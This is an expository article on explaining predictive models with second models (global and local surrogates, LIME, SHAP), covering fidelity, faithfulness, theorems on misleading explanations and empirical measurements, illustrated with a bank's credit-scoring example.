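# Explaining a predictive model with a second model: fidelity and stakeholder trust

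## How a second model comes to explain the first

Explainable machine learning is the part of computer science that tries to show people why a trained model produced its outputs. One common approach uses two models. The *predictive model* makes or informs a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or which patient to treat first. The *explanation model* is fitted to the predictive model's behaviour or internals and supplies what people read as the explanation. Specialists call the result a *post-hoc explanation* because it comes after training and does not change the predictive model.

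Tools of this kind are now common in finance. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, summarised a November 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which 81% of respondents who used AI also used some explainability method. The most popular methods were rankings of input features and Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs.

### A lender with two models

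A bank might use a model to score credit applicants from data such as their payment history, the share of available credit they already use, and the length of their credit history. The scores rank applicants by their risk of default. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit FinRegLab drew up with a working group of banks, gives an example of a policy under which a lender automatically approves applicants who score 700 or above, rejects those who score below 600, and looks more closely at everyone in between.

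Suppose the bank's model uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. An applicant scores 580 and the bank refuses her. The employee who handles her file sees two lines on the screen, "card balances high relative to limits" and "recent late payments", but never sees the trees. A separate program produced those lines by running the scoring model on altered versions of the application and summarizing the results in a few numbers. The employee, the applicant, the bank's risk managers and its regulator are all *stakeholders*, people with an interest in the model's decisions, and most of them will only ever see the second program's output.

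The bank could have used an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for people to read directly. The usual reason not to is accuracy. Banks want better predictions of credit risk and more customers, according to FinRegLab, and machine learning can pick up patterns that older scoring methods miss, though it is disputed whether this always improves accuracy. The drawback is that the bank ends up with a *black box*, a predictive model whose workings users cannot read because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

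A second model can be necessary when the first is secret, even if the first is simple enough to understand directly. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) wanted to audit risk scores such as COMPAS, which US courts use to assess defendants, and the loan grades of the online lender Lending Club. Outsiders could obtain the scores but not the formulas. In other cases, the predictive model is already in use, and replacing it would cost more than adding an explanation. A method that needs only the ability to run the model can also be used on the model's replacement, an advantage that the designers of such methods advertise.

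### Copying the whole model

A *surrogate* is an explanation model that imitates the predictive model's outputs in a form people can read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum. A *global* surrogate covers all inputs. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the method for car insurance, and it applies to the bank with little change. The analyst trains the predictive model as usual, on past borrowers and whether they repaid. She then collects applications, runs the predictive model on each and records the scores. Finally, she fits a readable model to predict the recorded scores from the applications.

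The last step doesn't use data on whether those applicants repaid, so if the scoring model wrongly penalises people who have recently moved house, a good surrogate penalises them too. Tan and colleagues made use of this by training one transparent model on the black box's scores and another on the true outcomes, then treating the differences between the two as clues to what the black box was doing.

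A decision tree fitted in this way soon runs short of data because each split divides the examples, leaving only a handful in the deepest branches. But the analyst can make up new inputs and label them by running the predictive model. Craven and Shavlik did this for neural networks in the 1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses at least 1,000 examples, real or made up, to choose each split, and it first expands the branch where doing so could most increase the tree's agreement with the network. TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, within the branch's limits, so it can produce cases that would never occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

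In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs and sampled from the region belonging to each branch of the extracted tree. They applied the method to a random forest (many decision trees that vote) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, and extracted a tree of 31 nodes.

*Fidelity* measures how good the copy is. Write b for the predictive model and e for the explanation model. When both output classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", fidelity is the share of inputs on which they agree:

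fidelity = (number of test inputs x for which e(x) = b(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs)

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write it as one minus the expected disagreement, which comes to the same thing when every mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores the usual measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(b(x) − e(x))² ÷ Σ(b(x) − b̄)²

Here b̄ is the average of the predictive model's scores. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces those scores exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score for everyone.

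Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the truth. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity by treating the black box's output as the right answer, even where that output is wrong. Craven and Shavlik reported both measures. On a heart-disease data set, their network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the tree extracted from it 81.8%, while the tree agreed with the network on 94.1%. On the task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree's accuracy (87.6%) was slightly higher than its fidelity to the network (85.7%).

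The meaning of a fidelity figure also depends on the mix of cases behind it. If the bank's model refuses nine applicants in ten, a surrogate that always predicts "refuse" has a fidelity of 90%. This is one reason to prefer the F1 score for two-class problems, as Bastani and colleagues do, since it depends on how well the surrogate identifies the class of interest.

### Explaining one prediction with LIME

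A global surrogate small enough to read may be a poor copy of a complicated model. A *local* surrogate has to imitate the model only for a single prediction and the inputs near it, which is much easier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any predictive model the analyst can run.

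One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain its verdict on one post, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Represent the post as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it outputs.
4. Weight each copy by its nearness to the original, so that a copy missing two words counts for more than a copy missing forty.
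5. Fit a weighted sum to the recorded probabilities, using no more than a fixed number of words.

The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. They form a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the prediction. In symbols, LIME looks for the e that minimises

Σ π(z) · (b(z) − e(z))² + Ω(e)

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight for nearness and Ω(e) is a penalty on complexity. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The analyst sets the width σ, which fixes how quickly distant copies stop mattering. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop. For an image-recognition network it took about ten minutes.

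The newsgroup classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, and most people would have used it on the strength of that figure alone. LIME's explanation of one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The second model had therefore exposed a fault that the accuracy figure hid. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will describe a model well where it is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest estimating the fit and giving the user that estimate with the explanation.

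### How the neighbourhood changes the explanation

An analyst using LIME chooses how far from the input to sample. The effect of this choice is easy to compute for a predictive model with a single input. Suppose the model is b(x) = x³ and we want to explain its output at x = 1 with a straight line.

For the function x³, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 give the outputs 0, 1 and 8. The average input is 1 and the average output is 3, so with equal weights the least-squares slope is [(−1)(−3) + (0)(−2) + (1)(5)] ÷ [1 + 0 + 1] = 8 ÷ 2 = 4. The inputs −1, 1 and 3 give the outputs −1, 1 and 27, with an average of 9, and the equally weighted slope is [(−2)(−10) + (0)(−8) + (2)(18)] ÷ [4 + 0 + 4] = 56 ÷ 8 = 7. The true slope at x = 1, from the derivative 3x², is 3.

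| Line | Slope | Value at x = 1 (the model gives 1) | R² on the points used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Fitted to −1, 1, 3 | 7 | 9 | 0.80 |
| Tangent at x = 1 | 3 | 1 | not fitted |

The model is the same in every row. In general, points at distance h on either side of 1 give a slope of 3 + h², so the slope approaches 3 only as the neighbourhood shrinks. R² is of little use for detecting this problem, since both fitted lines score 0.8 or better but miss the prediction they are supposed to explain. Giving nearer points more weight helps somewhat. A line fitted to all five points has a slope of 6.4 with equal weights, and of about 4.9 if the outer pair counts for a tenth as much as the others.

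Both 4 and 7 are correct average rates of change, each over its own range of inputs. An applicant who plans a large change to her finances may care more about the average over a wide range than about the slope of the tangent. But "the effect of x is 7" can mislead a reader who doesn't know which range it covers. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, therefore ask analysts to state the neighbourhood, report the local R² and check whether the explanation holds up under a different random seed.

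### SHAP and the term "explanation model"

The phrase "explanation model" comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who use it for any interpretable approximation of the original model. They proposed treating every explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right, including explanations that look like nothing more than a list of numbers. Their method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), and its explanation model has the form

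e(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a starting value, and every other φ is the share of one feature.

The shares are Shapley values, which game theorists devised for splitting a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. To keep the example simple, assume the refused applicant differs from a typical approved customer only in her card balances and late payments. The approved customer scores 700. Putting the applicant's balances into his file lowers the score to 640. Putting in only her late payments lowers it to 660, and putting in both gives her own score of 580. Balances therefore lower the score by 60 points if they go in first and 80 if they go in second, an average of 70. Late payments lower it by 40 if they go in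 first and 60 if they go in second, an average of 50. The two shares add up to the whole gap of 120 points, and balances come first in the list of reasons because their share is larger.

This explanation can be written as the model e = 700 − 70 × (balances) − 50 × (late payments). It reproduces the scores of 700 and 580 exactly. For the two mixed files it gives 630 and 650, while the scoring model gives 640 and 660, because the two problems together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, which an additive model can't represent. The match at the applicant's own file is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show how well the sum describes the scoring model elsewhere.

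Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties: the shares add up to the model's output for the given input, absent features get zero, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that a LIME-type regression with one particular choice of weights yields exactly these values, and called this version Kernel SHAP. LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, and those weights do not yield Shapley values. The two methods are still closely related, since SHAP's shares also form a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one.

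SHAP requires a choice comparable to the choice of neighbourhood, namely which value replaces a feature treated as absent. A replacement is needed because a scoring model cannot run with the card balance left blank. SHAP averages over the values the feature might take, often assuming that features vary independently. Credit modellers often substitute the values of a reference applicant. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the references are applicants who passed. The method groups the applicant's characteristics into six blocks and swaps each block in as a whole, which takes 2⁶ = 64 runs of the model per reference. It then averages over the references, and the block with the largest share becomes the leading candidate reason.

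The Shapley rule does not specify which references to use. If the bank had compared its applicant with an approved customer whose card balances were as high as hers, balances would have received a share of zero and late payments would have accounted for the whole gap. The first reason on the screen would then have been different, even with the same scoring model and the same applicant.

### Explanations without a second model

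Some explanations involve only the predictive model. A bank that scores applicants with a ten-line decision tree can print the tree. In a linear model, the coefficients show how much weight each input has. As Lundberg and Lee put it, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Without a second model, the question of fidelity does not arise.

The importance scores that a tree ensemble computes from its own structure also fall outside the definition. The most common is Gini importance, which adds up how much each split on a feature helped to separate the classes. It outputs no predictions, so there is no e(x) to compare with b(x). Tree SHAP also uses the internals of a tree ensemble, to compute Shapley values quickly, but it counts as an explanation model here because it produces an additive model separate from the ensemble.

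In engineering, "surrogate" also means a fast emulator that stands in for a slow physical simulation, as in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026). Such an emulator is often a black box itself and may need its own explanation model.

### Matching outputs, matching reasons and trust

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the predictive model's, whereas *faithfulness* is whether the explanation identifies what the model relied on. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on postcode, and a surrogate reproduces its decisions from income and length of residence, which track postcode closely. The surrogate's fidelity could be excellent even though the explanation omits the feature that mattered most. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that something like this can happen even at perfect fidelity.

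Researchers use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" inconsistently. Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when its outputs match the original model's for inputs near the one being explained. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "fidelity" for agreement with the model's internal workings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that other authors treat the terms as synonyms. A claim that a tool gives "high-fidelity explanations" is therefore ambiguous unless its makers say what they measured.

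Fidelity has a simple formula, but faithfulness has several. Shanklin and colleagues show that these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features named in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, a model might refuse anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or very high balances. If an applicant has both, an explanation that names only the bankruptcy does well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal. It fails on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse her for her high balances.

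Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Either kind of trust can be misplaced. *Warranted trust* is reliance in proportion to how trustworthy the model is, and Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading when it leads a user to trust an untrustworthy model or reject a sound one. Greater confidence after seeing an explanation is therefore desirable only if the model warrants it. A bank employee who finds "card balances high relative to limits" a sensible ground for refusal is judging the explanation, and that judgement applies to the model's several hundred trees only as far as the explanation describes them accurately.

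## What mathematics says about matching predictions

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still identify the wrong features, using an example small enough to check by hand.

### A perfect copy that names the wrong feature

The example has two input features, x₁ and x₂. The value of x₁ comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. The predictive model B outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The explanation model E outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

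L(E,B) is the share of cases on which the two models disagree. Because x₁ and x₂ have the same sign in every case that occurs, L(E,B) = 0 and fidelity is perfect. But E uses only x₁, which B does not use at all. If users would forbid x₂ but want to see x₁, a person who reads E will accept B, even though she would reject it if she could read it. Theorem 3.1 states that such pairs of models exist.

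High fidelity doesn't require perfect correlation. If the two features follow bell curves with correlation ρ, they share a sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.95 gives a fidelity of 90%, and 0.99 gives 95.5%.

The proof depends on measuring fidelity only on cases that occur. On the made-up input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, E outputs 1 and B outputs 0. An analyst who draws each feature separately, as TREPAN does, would find that the models agree on only half the inputs, but she would be including cases that never arise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether an analyst can tell rival surrogates apart by querying the model. When she can't, it recommends reporting the whole set of surrogates that fit equally well. Here she would report x₁ and x₂ as alternatives and state that she can't determine which is right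 from these data.

Correlated features cause a similar problem for importance rankings. Suppose that retraining with a different random seed can produce an equally accurate model that relies on x₁ instead of x₂. When the bank retrains, the ranking must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The bank can avoid this only by leaving the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general proof in four lines, which the proof checker Lean has verified.

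### Hiding a forbidden feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani's Theorem 3.2 covers features that are not exact duplicates. Suppose the bank's model B uses postcode, and its compliance officers would reject the model if they knew. The theorem's condition is

L(E,B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

- L(E,B) is the disagreement between B and its best readable surrogate E, which may use any feature.
- ε_R is the disagreement between B and B₊, the closest model to B that satisfies the officers' wishes about features. It is small when the other features allow B₊ to reconstruct postcode.
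- ε_A is the fidelity lost by holding a surrogate of B₊ to the same wishes. It should be close to zero, since B₊ doesn't use postcode anyway.
- ε₊ is the most disagreement with B that the officers will tolerate in an explanation.

If the condition holds, some surrogate E₊ omits postcode and still meets the officers' fidelity standard. Suppose the best surrogate disagrees with B on 2% of applicants, B₊ disagrees with B on 3%, and ε_A is 1%. The left-hand side is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.09. Officers who insist on 90% fidelity (ε₊ = 0.10) would accept E₊, which agrees with B on at least 91% of applicants.

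The proof uses the fact that if two classifiers disagree on an input, any third classifier disagrees with at least one of them. It follows that L(E₊,B) ≤ L(E₊,B₊) + ε_R. The definition of ε_A gives L(E₊,B₊) ≤ L(E,B₊) + ε_A, and the fact about disagreement also gives L(E,B₊) ≤ L(E,B) + ε_R. Combining the three inequalities produces the left-hand side of the condition, with ε_R counted twice.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With ε_R at 5%, the total rises to 0.13 and the theorem no longer guarantees that a misleading surrogate exists, although one might still exist. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the remaining features carry too little information to reconstruct postcode, because ε_R is then large. It assumes that people judge an explanation only by its fidelity and by which features appear in it, an assumption Lakkaraju and Bastani tested on law students.

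### Eight methods as one kind of approximation

Local explanations can disagree even when the model has only one feature. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all solve versions of the same problem. Each picks the readable model e that minimises

the average of ℓ(b, e, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ drawn from Z

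where b is the predictive model, x₀ is the input to explain, Z is the neighbourhood and ℓ measures the mismatch between b and e. All eight use a linear e. They differ in how they alter the input and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes. Take b(x) = x³ at x = 1 again:

| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes | 3 |
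| SmoothGrad | Adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation 1 | Slopes | 6 |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Adds the same noise | Outputs | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | Keeps the input or sets it to 0 | Outputs | 1 |

Like the lines fitted to x³ earlier, each answer is right for its own neighbourhood. Han and colleagues say this is why different tools often explain the same prediction differently.

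They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any readable model of the chosen type can achieve over all inputs. Then every explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. This follows from the definition of d. No readable model of that type has an error below d everywhere, so every explanation has an error of at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

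The best straight-line approximation to x³ between −1 and 1 is 0.75x, which is off by at most 0.25. Every other line is off by more than 0.25 somewhere in that range. For example, the tangent at 0 is very close to x³ near 0 but is off by 1 at both ends.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the predictive model. It is vacuous when d = 0, which happens when the predictive model is itself of the readable type. It also isn't a problem for a user who states in advance which neighbourhood she cares about, since she can fit an explanation to exactly that one.

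Even for a linear model, the user has to know what each method's numbers measure. If a linear score falls by 20 points per late payment and an applicant has three, the plain gradient is −20, while Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, with zero late payments as the reference, give −60. Only the −20 recovers the model in Han and colleagues' sense.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict countries' life expectancy and checked how well different explanation methods identified unimportant features. LIME and Kernel SHAP did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise.

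### What SHAP values leave open about small changes

An applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether feature attributions can answer questions like this. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on reference cases. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

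A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the score depends on income alone, the applicant earns 40,000 and the reference applicant earns 60,000. With one feature, completeness fixes the SHAP share as the score at 40,000 minus the score at 60,000. Here are three possible models, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Income | 35,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 | SHAP share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
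| Rising model | 570 | 580 | 590 | 600 | −20 |
| Falling model | 590 | 580 | 570 | 600 | −20 |
| Flat model | 580 | 580 | 580 | 600 | −20 |

Depending on the model, a raise of 5,000 increases the score by ten points, lowers it by ten points or leaves it unchanged, but the SHAP share is −20 in all three cases. The share can also change while the effect of that raise stays the same. Lowering the rising model's score at 60,000 to 560 changes the share to +20 without affecting the model's scores between 35,000 and 45,000.

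Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such models exist for any local behaviour and any attribution value. Consider a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its specificity is its worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour holds, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the second does. Their main theorem is

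specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no test based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. In particular, a share of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that drew this inference from Shapley values near zero.

The proof requires some of the reference cases to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, as 60,000 does here. It also requires a class of models rich enough to include functions with bends like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement. A bank could exclude the falling model by forcing its scores never to drop as income rises. But the applicant would then learn the direction from that constraint, not from the SHAP share, which still couldn't distinguish the rising model from the flat one.

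*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions as soon as one group of features is correlated. It proposes giving the whole group a single score instead.

Some methods do answer the applicant's question. For a linear model, most attribution methods work. For a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient works, and it would separate the three models in the table. The most general solution is to run the model on the changed input and look at the score. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random runs can detect an effect of size ε within distance δ with probability

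1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features under study, and ten features at once need about 20,000 runs for a little over 90%.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, studied how far an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced a prediction. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set of models is less able to fit random labels than the original set. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

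Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a tiny change to the function near an input can give it any slope there. This limits the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' work, since the "small enough" neighbourhood may be far too small to matter to an applicant. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either disclose limits on how sharply the model can change or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a stated region.

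### Surrogates that match on every input

Lakkaraju and Bastani's swap of x₁ for x₂ fails if the surrogate must match the predictive model on all possible inputs, including combinations that never occur. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) builds such surrogates for random forests. Every split in a forest compares one feature with a threshold. Together the thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest makes the same prediction everywhere inside a box. The algorithm searches for the smallest single tree that matches the forest's prediction in every box, solving small regions first and reusing those solutions for larger ones.

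Each feature multiplies the number of boxes, so ten features with nine thresholds each make ten billion boxes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Checking whether a given tree always makes the same predictions as a given forest is also NP-hard. In the worst case, the exact tree's depth is the sum of the depths of the forest's trees.

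Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six data sets, using forests of ten trees with at most three levels of splits. The table gives average numbers of leaves:

| Data set | Forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
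| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

An exact copy can therefore be smaller than the original, as it was for the credit data, or far too large to read. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took a fraction of a second for the credit data and 23 minutes for the breast cancer data. A faster version of the search, which guarantees an exact copy but not the smallest one, averaged 0.28 seconds. These forests were far smaller than a bank's forest of several hundred trees.

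Pruning removes any split that has no training examples on one side. It barely changed accuracy on new cases (80.3% on average, against 80.4%), but the surrogate is no longer guaranteed to match the original model where there are no data, so it loses the protection against swapping correlated features. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a compromise in which the surrogate must match on all plausible inputs. It could then ignore a male patient recorded as pregnant but would still have to match the model on unusual applicants who might exist.

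A surrogate that matches a model on every input computes the same function, so no algorithm can make it shorter than the shortest program for that function. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, concludes that any shorter surrogate must differ from the model on some input. A model that is longer than necessary, as the credit forests evidently were, can still be simplified.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, asked when a small tree can come close to a classifier without equalling it. For any classifier and any sufficiently simple family of yes-or-no tests, they proved that exactly one of three things is true:

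- Trees built from those tests can't approximate the classifier to every desired accuracy.
- Such trees exist, but no formula based on the desired accuracy limits their depth for all data.
- One fixed depth is enough for every desired accuracy and every distribution of data.

Suppose the classifier picks out the points inside a circle. A decision tree that tests only horizontal position can't match it, because those tests never separate a point inside the circle from a point outside it that is directly above. A tree that tests points against straight lines at any angle can match it, but the tree has to grow as the data get closer to the circle's edge. If there is an empty margin around the circle, the boundary of a polygon fits inside that margin, so a tree of fixed depth is enough. The theorem establishes only that such a tree exists, and finding it may still take a lot of computation.

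### What an exact copy leaves open

A surrogate that equals the predictive model on every input shows exactly how the model's output responds to its inputs, but not how the model computes that output. For example, a program might read an applicant's marital status, send married and unmarried applicants down separate branches, and apply the same income rule in both. A one-line surrogate that mentions only income would match the program on every input. An auditor could correctly conclude from the surrogate that marital status doesn't affect decisions, but wouldn't learn that the program reads it.

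Matching predictions also don't determine the order of a tree's steps. A bank that refuses anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or very high balances could check the bankruptcy first or the balances first. The two trees make the same decision on every input, but a reader who takes the top question as the most important reason will draw a different conclusion from each. In one example from Vidal and colleagues, the tree that exactly reproduced a forest's predictions began with a split that none of the forest's trees began with.

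Some researchers consider it a virtue for an explanation method to ignore a model's internals. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* discusses a principle called implementation invariance, under which two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should receive identical attributions, however differently they work inside. This principle is reasonable if "reasons" means the inputs that affect the output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does between input and output.

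### How often the bad cases arise

Lakkaraju and Bastani's Theorem 3.1 shows that one misleading pair exists. Han and colleagues' theorem guarantees that there is a bad neighbourhood but does not locate it, so it may be one where no applicant will ever fall. Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem is about the worst model in a large class, a model that training might never produce. None of these proofs gives a failure rate for models in use.

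Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of simple curves, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, for certain reference distributions, the sign of a SHAP value at x = 1 is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real data sets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but no better than guessing on the three image data sets. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple, which may explain the difference. The tabular results are encouraging for lenders, although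 these were small neural networks and many lenders use boosted trees.

A bank can also estimate the risk for its own model by training a second model without postcode to imitate the first, then counting how often the two disagree on new applicants. If they disagree on 3% of them, ε_R is at most about 0.03, and a surrogate that leaves out postcode could probably pass a 90% fidelity test.

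## Measurements of how well surrogates match

A surrogate's measured fidelity depends on the data, the predictive model and the cases used to compare the two models. Vidal and Ferry point out that most surrogates only have to agree with the predictive model on a finite set of cases.

### Lines and trees around a single prediction

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, trained a neural network with four hidden layers on each of eight data sets. They then explained its predictions with three versions of LIME: the usual weighted sum, an ordinary decision tree, and a "neural decision tree". The neural tree starts as an ordinary tree, but gradual transitions replace its sharp yes-or-no splits, so that training can adjust all the splits together. The table gives the average R² between the surrogate's outputs and the network's on altered copies of each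 input:

| Data set | Weighted sum | Tree | Neural tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover type | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The weighted sum did poorly on six of the eight data sets, even though it only had to describe the network near one input. The neural tree did better on every data set except Ames housing. A tree has to approximate a steady slope in steps, which may be why the weighted sum did better there.

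Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also repeated each explanation with fresh random samples and measured how similar the results were, with 1 meaning that the features' relative weights did not change. On California housing the weighted sum scored 0.999, so it gave nearly the same poor description every time. On Digits the neural tree scored 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the weighted sum. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could help an analyst find a more faithful explanation. It does little to help a refused loan applicant, who will see the results of one run and might have received different reasons from another.

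A local surrogate can fit badly because it is too simple or because its training points are too spread out. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compared three methods that help separate these causes. LIME fits a weighted sum to widely sampled points and gives distant points less weight. LEMON also fits a weighted sum, but samples directly from the neighbourhood. Their own method, HF-LIME, combines LEMON's sampling with a surrogate made of straight segments joined at bends.

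A comparison of LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME used five data sets, three kinds of predictive model and six neighbourhood widths. It measured the typical gap between the predictive model's probabilities and the surrogate's (the root mean square error, or RMSE) on 50,000 new points. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Better sampling therefore accounts for most of HF-LIME's 65% improvement over LIME. However, the test points came from the same kind of neighbourhood that LEMON and HF-LIME sample from, which gave both an advantage over LIME. HF-LIME's error was also not always the lowest. For the neural network on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, it was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON.

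The width often mattered more than the method, as it did for the lines fitted to x³. For a neural network trained on credit data, the errors at the narrowest width were 0.032 for LIME, 0.013 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. At LIME's default width, they were 0.650, 0.321 and 0.308. LIME therefore did worse than always predicting 0.5, which can never be off by more than 0.5. Even HF-LIME was typically off by about 0.3, which is the difference between a 40% and a 70% risk of default.

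### Copies of whole models

Global surrogates sometimes come much closer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and an analyst each built surrogates for 32 clinical models. The language model could only query each model and run calculations, and it took a median of 16 minutes. Its surrogates' log-odds differed from the clinical models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. Where a clinical model predicts a risk of 50%, errors of that size correspond to predictions of about 53% for the language model's surrogate and 55% for the analyst's.

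The language model's surrogates were least accurate for neural networks, with an average error of 0.269 and an R² of 0.923. The researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

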